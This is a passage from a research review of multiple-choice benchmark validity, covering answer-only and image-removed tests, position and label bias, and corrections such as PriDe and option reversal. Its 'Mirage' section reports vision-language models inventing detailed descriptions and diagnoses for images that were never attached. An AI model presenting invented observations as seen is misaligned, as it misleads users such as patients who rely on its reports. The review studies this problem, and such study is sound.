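A written explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues made three checks. First, models usually gave the same answer with reasoning as they did when answering directly. Second, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the model's reasoning trace more than 90% of the time. Third, they altered 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the correct option or replacing an option with "banana". The models always mentioned the change or switched their answer.

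These results rule out some obvious failures, but a trace could pass all three checks and still leave out the real reason for an answer. For example, a model might favour the third option and then write a convincing argument for whatever is there, and GPT-5 could easily predict the answer from that argument. The altered items don't rule this out either, because a duplicate or a banana is much easier to notice and mention than a slight preference for a position. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence".

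Changing an item can give more direct evidence. In one ARC item, the options for demonstrating a reaction that releases heat were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, explaining in its trace that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. This supports the model's explanation, at least for this item.

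### A law exam with the questions hidden

More recent models can do much better on some tests without the questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the wording of the civil code can recognise the right phrase without seeing the question.

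Ovcharov first tried to remove such items. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times, seeing only the options in random order, and was correct 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would do this on fewer than one. Ovcharov discarded every item that it answered correctly at least five times, leaving 8,128 after a few other exclusions. Haiku scored 20.4% on this filtered set.

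Other models then answered the filtered items without the questions. A was correct for 29.0% of the items and D for only 22.3%, so a preference for A could raise a model's score. Ovcharov therefore used the same sum, b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄, to calculate the accuracy each model would get from its position preferences alone, and subtracted this from its actual accuracy to get the excess.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Expected from positions | Excess, in points |
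|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 32% | 29% | 26% | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

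GPT-5.6 answered more than half of the items correctly, even though the filter had removed the ones that were easy for Haiku. Its answers were spread almost evenly across the options, as SeViLA's were on NExT-QA with black frames. Llama 3.1 8B also scored above chance, but almost entirely because it nearly always answered A. Without the correction, Llama would seem to be using cues in the options.

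Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position preference but also made some use of the options' content. Ovcharov showed this by placing the correct answer to 400 of the filtered items in each of the four slots in turn. Sonnet scored 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. If its choices had nothing to do with content, its accuracy for each slot would equal how often it chose that slot, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. They added up to 142.7%, an average of 35.7%. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 200.9% and differed little between slots.

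The exam and its answers had been public since July 2024, so the stronger models might have remembered them. Ovcharov checked this by hiding one wrong option and asking the models for its exact wording, which they could not work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of the cases tested and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those items with the question hidden, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for their scores. This comparison is imprecise. For Gemini, the difference was −3 points, with a confidence interval from −20 to +14.

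Reasoning made little difference here as well. Asking Sonnet to work step by step raised its accuracy on the 400 items from 34.3% to 38.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. With the questions restored, the same instruction raised it from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant.

### Options with little content

Ovcharov found no leak in LEXam, a test built from Swiss law exams. Its options are references, such as "i and iii", to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on 1,655 items without the questions, which is slightly below chance. They scored 80.8% and 64.2% when the questions were included.

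Items of this kind suit the removal test much better than the Ukrainian ones. Without the question, a model has almost no reason to choose "i and iii" over "ii and iii", so a strong preference for one answer position would be hard to explain as a response to clues about the answer. However, the format is practical only for certain questions.

Rewriting the options can create new cues. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in a sample of the Ukrainian items with correct answers to other questions, so that every option would be a true statement of law. Sonnet's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The options therefore still contained information about the answer, but that information now led the model away from the correct option.

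Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found similar problems in other revised tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They used a test's own training items where these existed, and otherwise trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version made partly to reduce this problem. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten by adding wrong answers written by a language model. The model scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

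Training can teach a model to use cues that it might not otherwise use, so the 41% score after training is a better measure of how many cues the options contain. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without the questions, which is still more than twice chance. That score is more relevant to how an ordinary model would behave in a removal test.

### Choosing the truth without the question

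TruthfulQA is a safety benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version paired one correct answer with several wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), showed that two simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without using the question.

Turner's first rule is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be correct. In an item about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option says it is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, so neither can be the only correct answer. The second rule is to choose the odd one out, which in this item is the option about the loss of childhood innocence. Turner got the 79.6% by labelling 256 items by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules, still without seeing the questions,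 compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

The benchmark's makers responded with a new version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They reduced each item to one correct and one incorrect answer, so that neither can be the odd one out. They chose the incorrect answer by hand to express the intended misconception and, where possible, to match the correct one in length and format.

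The makers also argued that past scores were probably valid. If models had been using the extra options to narrow down the answer, capable models should have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one. This is weak evidence, because the new version is much easier to guess. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. With two options, it will guess half of the rest correctly and score 80%. With five options and no shortcuts, it will score 68%. If Turner's rules raised its success rate on the remaining items from 20% to 45%, it would score 78%, still below its 80% on the new version. The makers' comparison could miss substantial use of shortcuts.

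The new version still contains cues to the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained their model to score 83% on it without the questions, where chance is 50%. *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026) describes a much simpler classifier that reached 68.9% using six features of an answer's wording, including its length, how much it hedges and whether it begins with a negation. About 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, because the test asks about misconceptions and the truthful reply is often "No".

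The paper's remedy was to remove the pairs of answers that most helped the classifier. This left 476 of 790 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models changed little. Ovcharov's results are a reason for caution, though, because a stronger model may find cues that six simple features don't capture.

A model may also score well without the question because it guesses the question correctly from the options. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this from the use of shortcuts. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer items from the options alone and guess the missing question. The researchers counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the correct answer but guessed a question with a different meaning from the original. On TruthfulQA, requiring a different meaning reduced the apparent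 share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. A language model judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with people on 82% of a validation set drawn from twelve benchmarks.

The 6% is probably too low, because guessing the question correctly doesn't rule out using a shortcut. TruthfulQA's options often repeat much of the question. A reader of four statements about what "Puff the Magic Dragon" means can tell what the question was, but may still choose the odd one out. Whether the model inferred the question or used a shortcut, the options gave it a reason to prefer one of them, which undermines the use of such items in a removal test.

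## Images removed from vision-language models

When the image is removed from a visual question, the model still has the question text and the options, which give it more to work with than the options alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) measured how well recent vision-language models answer from this text. The models kept most of their accuracy and often wrote as if they had seen the image.

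### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to the models with no image attached. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged each reply and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers also told the models to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100%.

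The invented details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The models were evidently describing what such an image would be likely to show.

Those expectations can favour particular answers. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. The model often answered "normal", but it named diseases much more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If "melanoma" were an option in a multiple-choice question, the model might choose it wherever it appeared in the list. This would be an individual prior, but it can look like position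 bias in a count of option IDs if the same kind of answer tends to appear in the same place.

### Accuracy with and without the image

To measure how much of a model's accuracy survives without images, the researchers defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

Without the images, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70 to 80% of their original accuracy on average across six benchmarks, including Video-MME. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top. In the multiple-choice tests, models were instructed that they "MUST select exactly one answer", whether or not they had the image.

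The mirage score includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% on a four-option test with images, and guesses at random without them, has a mirage score of 50%. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 65% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 77%. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, which may partly explain why the medical scores were so high. Weak models can also get high mirage scores. Video-LLaMA's accuracy on Video-MME was 32.7% with the video and 28.8% with black frames, so its mirage score would be 88%, although its accuracy with black frames was less than four points above chance.

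Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer figure. The table does this for two of the benchmarks, using the correct-answer counts that Asadi and colleagues report for three of the models. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions with five options. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and the items used here have four options.

| Model and test | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Mirage score after subtracting chance |
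|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

These figures don't quite fit the researchers' statement that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 39.9 points higher with them.

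All six accuracies without images are far above chance, so the text of these items often favours the correct option. MMMU-Pro is striking because its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. As with the Ukrainian law exam, later models did well on the remaining questions.

### What the remaining text gives away

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The questions came from the training set of a benchmark called ReXVQA. On ReXVQA's held-out test, the model beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

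The wording of these questions and options must therefore contain strong cues, at least for a model trained to use them. Ordinary models also seem to have learned something about the tests, because naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both tests where the researchers tried it.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why training produces models that answer without looking. Write Q for the text of an item, V for the image and A for the answer. A model's training loss measures how badly it predicts the answers. The lowest loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with the image by

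H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds to the text. If the text already predicts the answer well, I is small, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't trained to respond to them.

An item without its image is ill-defined whenever H(A | Q) is above zero, but the text can still give a model reason to prefer one option. A sensible model has no preference only if the text makes every option equally likely, which for four options means an entropy of 2 bits. Suppose the text instead makes the options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% likely. The entropy is about 1.36 bits, so the item is ill-defined, but a sensible model that had to name the most likely answer would choose the first option every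 time.

### Exam questions that seemed to need the picture

The difference between these two conditions can be large. For *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ puzzles. They tried to keep only questions that depend on a diagram, chart, map or other picture. OpenAI's o3 labelled each question by whether the text alone determined the answer, and people checked the labels. The text was sufficient for only 185 questions (7.26%).

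Five vision-language models received the questions and options as text, with and without the picture. Their average accuracy without the picture was 51.47%, which was 21.27 points lower than with it but almost twice the chance level of 25.92%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.01% without the picture.

The 185 questions can't explain this. A model that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would score

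0.0726 + 0.9274 × 0.2592 = 0.313,

or about 31%. The other 20 points must come mostly from questions that the checkers had labelled as needing the picture. The labels may well be right, because a text can leave the answer undetermined and still make one option much more likely than the others.

Dang and colleagues classified the replies of two models to see where the correct answers came from. Gemini 3 Pro used knowledge of the subject or eliminated implausible options in 78% of its replies, and 68% of those replies were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 63% of its replies, of which 52% were correct.

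The researchers classified another 29% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies as random guesses, but 36.3% of those were correct. With about 740 such replies, that accuracy is more than six standard deviations above chance. Either the model used something in the text rather than guessing at random, or the positions it favoured were correct unusually often. Knowing how often it chose each option would help to distinguish these explanations.

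Memorisation seems to have had a small effect. Gemini 3 Pro's output included claims to remember 253 of the questions, but only 56 of those claims matched the original exams, and the model answered just 54% of the 253 correctly. This check can miss memorised answers, since a model can use one without its output showing this.

All five models answered the same 497 questions correctly without the picture. If they had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about three questions. Even if each model had an independent 51.47% chance of answering each question correctly, they would all have been right on only about 92. The cues were therefore concentrated in certain questions, and a removal test could exclude many of those questions before counting how often a model chooses each option.

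The study also offers some evidence on whether preferences without the picture carry over to complete items, as BOLD assumes. When a model answered a complete item incorrectly, its answer matched the one it gave without the picture 42% of the time on average. Dang and colleagues interpret a match as the model sticking to its expectations and ignoring the picture. But two random picks from the same three wrong options would match a third of the time, so chance could account for up to about 33 of the 42 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 47%, so it probably did carry over some preferences, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's 33% could be due to chance. The figures also don't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a plausible answer.

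### A test with no options to choose from

Accuracy without images was much lower on a benchmark that asks for written answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about what people can infer from an image or video clip, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. A language model marks each answer against a list of required points. The best model, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, which would give it a mirage score of only 12%.

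This low score has at least two possible causes. The model had no options to compare or eliminate, and the prompt for the test without images told it not to guess if it lacked information, whereas Asadi and colleagues had required an answer. The two results are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-6-astra relies less on text than the earlier models.

Most of the correct answers were to questions with two possible replies, such as whether a rowing boat had passed in front of or behind another boat. Guo and colleagues ran the test three times. GPT-6-astra answered 67 questions correctly at least once, but only four correctly every time. Someone answering 77 two-way questions by coin toss, three times each, would expect to get about 67 right at least once and about ten right every time. The model's results look like guesses, apart from a few questions whose wording gave the answer away.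 For example, the model correctly suggested a flood when asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing.

Questions with written answers seem to give away less about the correct answer than multiple-choice questions do, but they can't replace them in a removal test for position or token bias because they have no options for the model to favour.

### When five models guess

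Researchers often look for questions that give away their answers by checking whether any of several models can answer them without the image. Ahmed and colleagues ran this check on 4,751 visual questions, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. At least one of the five gave the correct answer without the image on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. This could suggest that most of those questions could be answered from their text.

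However, the rule also flags items that a model gets right by luck. If an item has k options, a random guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. The probability that at least one of n independent guesses is correct is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

If five models guess independently and at random among four options, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The rule would flag about three-quarters of the items on a four-option test even if their text contained no cues.

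| Options per item | Flagged by chance, three models | Flagged by chance, five models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 41.0% |

The study flagged a multiple-choice item if at least one of five models answered it correctly. The items had between two and ten options, and random guessing would have flagged 69.9% of them. Only 61.0% were flagged, but this doesn't show that the items were free of cues. Models tend to choose the same answers, which reduces the number of items that at least one of them gets right. If all five always chose the same option and were right a quarter of the time, the rule would flag only 25% of four-option items. The models also didn't always answer, and GPT-5.5 gave an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images.

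The models' average accuracy is more informative, because adding more models does not inflate it. On MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, including the images raised the average from just 57% to 60%, counting only questions to which a model replied both times. On DocVQA, where the answer is usually written in a scanned document, the images raised it from 12% to 89%. On MMMU-Pro, it was 6% without the images and 10% with them. Both figures are well below chance, probably because the study limited the length of replies, which cut off some long answers before they reached a conclusion.

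### A missing image, a black image and the wrong image

A model may respond differently depending on how an image is removed, including whether the prompt mentions that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's usual answers without images to those it gave when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The model was less accurate with this prompt on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the prompt in 23 categories, better in five and equally well in two.

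The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that assumes there is an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is plausible, but the notice also included an instruction to give a reason for the answer, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. The researchers tested only one model and acknowledge that their explanation is an inference. Whatever the mechanism, the model answered differently from the same remaining text depending on how the prompt described the missing image.

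Researchers also have to choose what to put in the image's place. Ahmed and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions with a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind (such as another chest X-ray) or a wrong image of a different kind. They measured how often a model answered as if the image supported its answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this with 73.9% of the black images, 37.5% of the wrong images of the same kind and 23.7% of those of a different kind.

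Black images caused the most unsupported answers, although they should be the easiest to recognise as useless. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a model that described what a wrong image showed was not counted as giving an unsupported answer, and a black image contains nothing to describe. Comparison with human judgements also suggested that the automatic judge overestimated the rates of unsupported answers.

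Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its overall rate on a separate set of questions, from 44.7% to 89.9%. A prompt that demands an option ID, as most removal tests do, may have a similar effect. After the researchers trained the model to decline almost every question with a black image, it also declined 14.8% of questions with the right image, up from 2.6%.

The choice among these substitutes can affect the result of a removal test. With a black image, as in Loginova and colleagues' experiments, a model must rely on the text and its own expectations. With the wrong chest X-ray, it may give a sensible answer about that X-ray, so if it chooses some options more often than others, this could partly reflect what the wrong images show. If a model favoured the second option with a missing image, a black one and a wrong one, that would be better evidence of position bias than any one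 of those results.

### Deleting or rewriting the leaky items

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for deleting items that can be answered without their images. It tests every model in a comparison without the images and removes each item that at least one model gets right. When the models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

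If three models had guessed at random, B-Clean would still have removed about 49% of a five-option test and 58% of a four-option one. It removed more than that, which fits the other evidence that these benchmarks contain cues. But it must also have deleted many sound questions just because a model happened to guess correctly.

The cleaning also makes scores on the remaining items hard to interpret. These are the items that all the models got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and gave the same answers again would score zero. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing with five options. Part of this fall probably comes from the selection, so 15.4% is not a sound measure of the model's visual ability. The researchers warn against using the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

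B-Clean can also unbalance a balanced answer key, which is a drawback for research on selection bias. If a model always chooses the second option when it has no image, B-Clean deletes every item whose correct answer is second. Cleaning the test would then lower this model's score because of its position bias, even if the original items contained no cues.

A stricter rule for deletion avoids most of these problems. As a check on their results, Dang and colleagues removed only the 497 questions that all five models had answered correctly without the picture. Average accuracy on complete items fell from 66.8% to 62.8%, and the models kept the same ranking. This rule removes almost no questions because of lucky guesses, but it keeps any question that even one model got wrong without the picture, however easily the others could answer it.

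Multiple-choice questions that give away their answers can be rewritten instead of deleted. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this for PoVisLE, a test of Polish language and culture described in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* Its 2,366 questions about images include 855 multiple-choice items with two to eight options. In one check, the researchers gave eleven models the image and the options without the question, and reviewed items with a success rate above about 60%. They could write more plausible wrong options, add more options, include "none of the above" or make the question open-ended. In a second check, they gave models the question without the image, and rewrote or removed questions that the models could still answer.

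The 60% threshold makes lucky guesses much less of a problem than in B-Clean. If it requires at least seven of the eleven models to be correct, independent guessing would cause it to flag fewer than 1% of four-option items, but still 27% of two-option items.

PoVisLE's scoring also gives little credit for guessing or position bias. For each multiple-choice item, Kołos and colleagues rotate the options so that the correct answer appears once in every position. A model gets the point only if it chooses the correct answer every time. A model that always picks the second option gets no points, and one that guesses at random among four options gets the point 0.4% of the time.

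The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 71.45% on PoVisLE. The researchers conclude from tests without the image or the question that cues in the text or the options are not enough to solve the benchmark. These tests are good evidence that the benchmark measures more than guessing, but a removal test needs items whose remaining parts give no reason to prefer any option. The strict scoring can hide such reasons, because a model gets the point only if it chooses the correct option in all four arrangements. A model with an independent 60% chance of being correct in each arrangement would get the point just 13% of the time.

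## Measuring the preference on complete items by reordering the options

An emptied item may not show the same preference as a complete one, as SeViLA's results showed. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the item complete and moving the option texts among the IDs. A model that chooses by content will pick the same text whichever ID it is under, while a model that chooses by label or position will keep picking the same ID.

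*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from ARC. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Park and Lee rotated the texts through four orders, so that each text appeared once at each ID, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered A every time. It was right in the original order, where A was heat, and wrong in the other three. When heat was at B or C, it still got 44% of the probability, but whichever text was at A got 56%. The model evidently could partly identify the answer, but its preference for A was stronger. A test that used only the original order would have counted the item as one the model could answer.

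### Changing the labels or taking them away

The main method based on reordering is PriDe, short for Debiasing with Prior Estimation. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 20 models with MMLU, ARC and the five-option CommonsenseQA. They first tried simpler remedies on gpt-3.5-turbo, whose spread of recall on MMLU (how much its accuracy varied with the ID of the correct option) was 5.5 percentage points. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled and to consider them fairly raised the spread to 6.1. Asking it to think step by step lowered the spread only to 4.5.

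Replacing the letters did not remove the bias either. The figure was 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. A bias based only on position should be about the same whichever symbols are used, so this variation is further evidence that the labels matter.

Removing the labels reduced the bias much more, but Zheng and colleagues advise against it because it usually lowered accuracy. The average loss across the 20 models was 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. Their advice is less convincing for prompts with five solved examples, where removing the labels raised average accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU, 1.6 on ARC and 4.0 on CommonsenseQA.

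PriDe keeps the labels and does not separate the two biases, so its prior for A includes bias toward both the label and the first position.

### Swapping two options

Suppose an experimenter asks a model twice whether a dolphin is a mammal or a fish, swapping the order of the two options the second time.

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is "mammal", B is "fish" | 96% | 4% |
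| A is "fish", B is "mammal" | 60% | 40% |

The model answers A both times, but it is much less sure when A is wrong. Its prior for each ID is the square root of the product of that ID's two probabilities, rescaled so that the priors add up to one. The square roots are √(0.96 × 0.60) = 0.759 for A and √(0.04 × 0.40) = 0.126 for B, which gives a prior of 85.7% for A and 14.3% for B.

Dividing each option's probability by the prior for its letter corrects the answers. In the second order, A gets 0.60 ÷ 0.857 = 0.70 and B gets 0.40 ÷ 0.143 = 2.80, which rescale to 20% for "fish" and 80% for "mammal". The first order also gives 80% for "mammal". Before correction, "fish" scored higher in the second order because the model's six-to-one preference for A outweighed its four-to-one preference for the correct answer, "mammal".

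The general method starts from the equation that Loginova and colleagues later used for BOLD, observed = prior × debiased ÷ Z. Here the debiased probability is that of the text standing at the ID. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log observed = log prior + log debiased − log Z.

Now average this over n rotations of n options. Each text has stood at each ID exactly once, so the average of the "log debiased" term is the same for every ID. So is the average of log Z. Writing C for these two constants together,

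average of log observed for ID i = log prior for ID i + C.

Applying softmax to the averages removes C and leaves the prior. The square roots in the dolphin example do the same for two options.

Reordering the options doesn't require the content to be uninformative. BOLD requires the debiased probabilities to be equal on an emptied item, but here they can be split 80 to 20 and still cancel. A clue in an option's text moves with the text, so it can't be mistaken for a preference for an ID. An uneven answer key doesn't distort the measurement either, because the rotations put every correct answer at every ID.

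### What has to stay the same

For the cancellation to work, Zheng and colleagues assume that reordering the options changes neither the model's belief about each text nor its prior for the question, and that the belief and the prior combine by multiplication. An option such as "both A and B" breaks the assumption about belief, since its meaning changes when the texts move. "None of the above" might be a milder case, because a reader expects it at the end.

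PriDe also applies one average prior to a whole test. To justify this, Zheng and colleagues report that the priors were stable whether they were estimated from 2% or 20% of the items. A prior from one subject area also usually worked in another, though accuracy could drop slightly when the areas were very different.

The prompt has to stay the same too. Llama-30B was biased against C with no solved examples in the prompt and towards C with five. A prior measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even when the items are identical.

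### What PriDe costs and how well it works

PriDe runs the model on every order of a small sample of items, and once on each of the rest. If the sample is a fraction α of the test, the total number of runs per item is

1 + α(n − 1).

With four options and 5% of the items used to estimate the preference, PriDe averages 1.15 runs per item. Zheng and colleagues compared it with cyclic permutation, which takes four runs per item because it rotates the options of every item and averages the probabilities that each option's text receives. The table shows results on MMLU without solved examples, with the spread of recall in percentage points.

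| Model | Spread, uncorrected | PriDe | Cyclic | Accuracy, uncorrected | PriDe | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 35.8% | 40.2% | 46.6% |
| llama-30B | 8.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 53.1% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 12.4 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 51.5% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 12.8 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 59.4% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 64.0% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
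| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 67.2% | 68.0% | 69.8% |

PriDe removed most of the bias from some models but made llama-2-70B slightly more uneven. Across all 20 models, it raised average MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 4.9 for cyclic permutation. Besides removing bias, cyclic permutation benefits from combining four attempts at every question.

PriDe raises accuracy only slightly but changes many answers. In one run, it altered 11.8% of llama-30B's answers. Of these, 31.4% went from wrong to right, 25.2% went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong option to another. PriDe mostly altered answers that the model had given with low confidence.

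Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's estimated prior for each option ID with its accuracy on items where that ID was correct. The two usually agreed well, though only moderately for llama-2-7B and two other models. This check is useful because it uses the complete items that the correction is meant for.

### Answers that still change with the order

If the assumptions held exactly, removing each item's own prior would make a model choose the same text in every order, except when options tie. Ok and colleagues tested how close PriDe comes to this with 41 open models and twelve benchmarks. They measured the flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen text changes across the rotations.

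An answer that stays on one text lands once on each ID over the four orders, so it can't make the overall counts uneven. Only answers that change can do that. Suppose a model keeps its answer on 80 of 100 items and answers A in every order on the other 20. A's share of all the answers is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%. Ok and colleagues show that, for any set of orders in which each text stands equally often at each ID,

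spread of all answers = flip rate × spread of the changing answers,

where a spread is the standard deviation of the IDs' shares. A small overall spread can therefore come from many flips with a weak lean or a few flips with a strong one.

The table shows their results on tests with at least three options. Accuracy range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when all the correct answers are placed at each option ID in turn. The reversal method, which other researchers proposed earlier, presents each question with its options in a given order and in reverse. It then multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option's text and picks the text with the largest product.

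| Method | Accuracy range, in points | Items that stop flipping | Items that start flipping | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 |

PriDe narrowed the accuracy range considerably but left the number of flips almost unchanged. Fewer of the unstable answers landed on the favoured letter. Some of the remaining flips may come from items whose own prior differs from the average, and others may occur because the model's ranking of the option texts depends on their order. Ok and colleagues did not separate these causes.

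They also added artificial preferences of known shape to the models' scores on MMLU, and PriDe largely removed each one. This shows that the calculation works when a preference has the form it assumes, but not that the models' own preferences have that form.

Reversal has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't cancel a preference for the outer options over the inner ones, because A and D only swap places. SeViLA had roughly this preference when all the options were identical. Reversal does cancel a preference that declines steadily from A to D, because a text that gains in one order loses in the other. Reversal also made some answers stable without making them right. The share of items on which a model chose the same wrong text in every order rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy.

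Training could have a similar effect. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses PriDe as a baseline, presents a way to train models to give the same answer regardless of the order of the options. According to Ok and colleagues, this method rewards a model for giving the answer it chose most often, even if that answer is wrong.

### When the options are hard to tell apart

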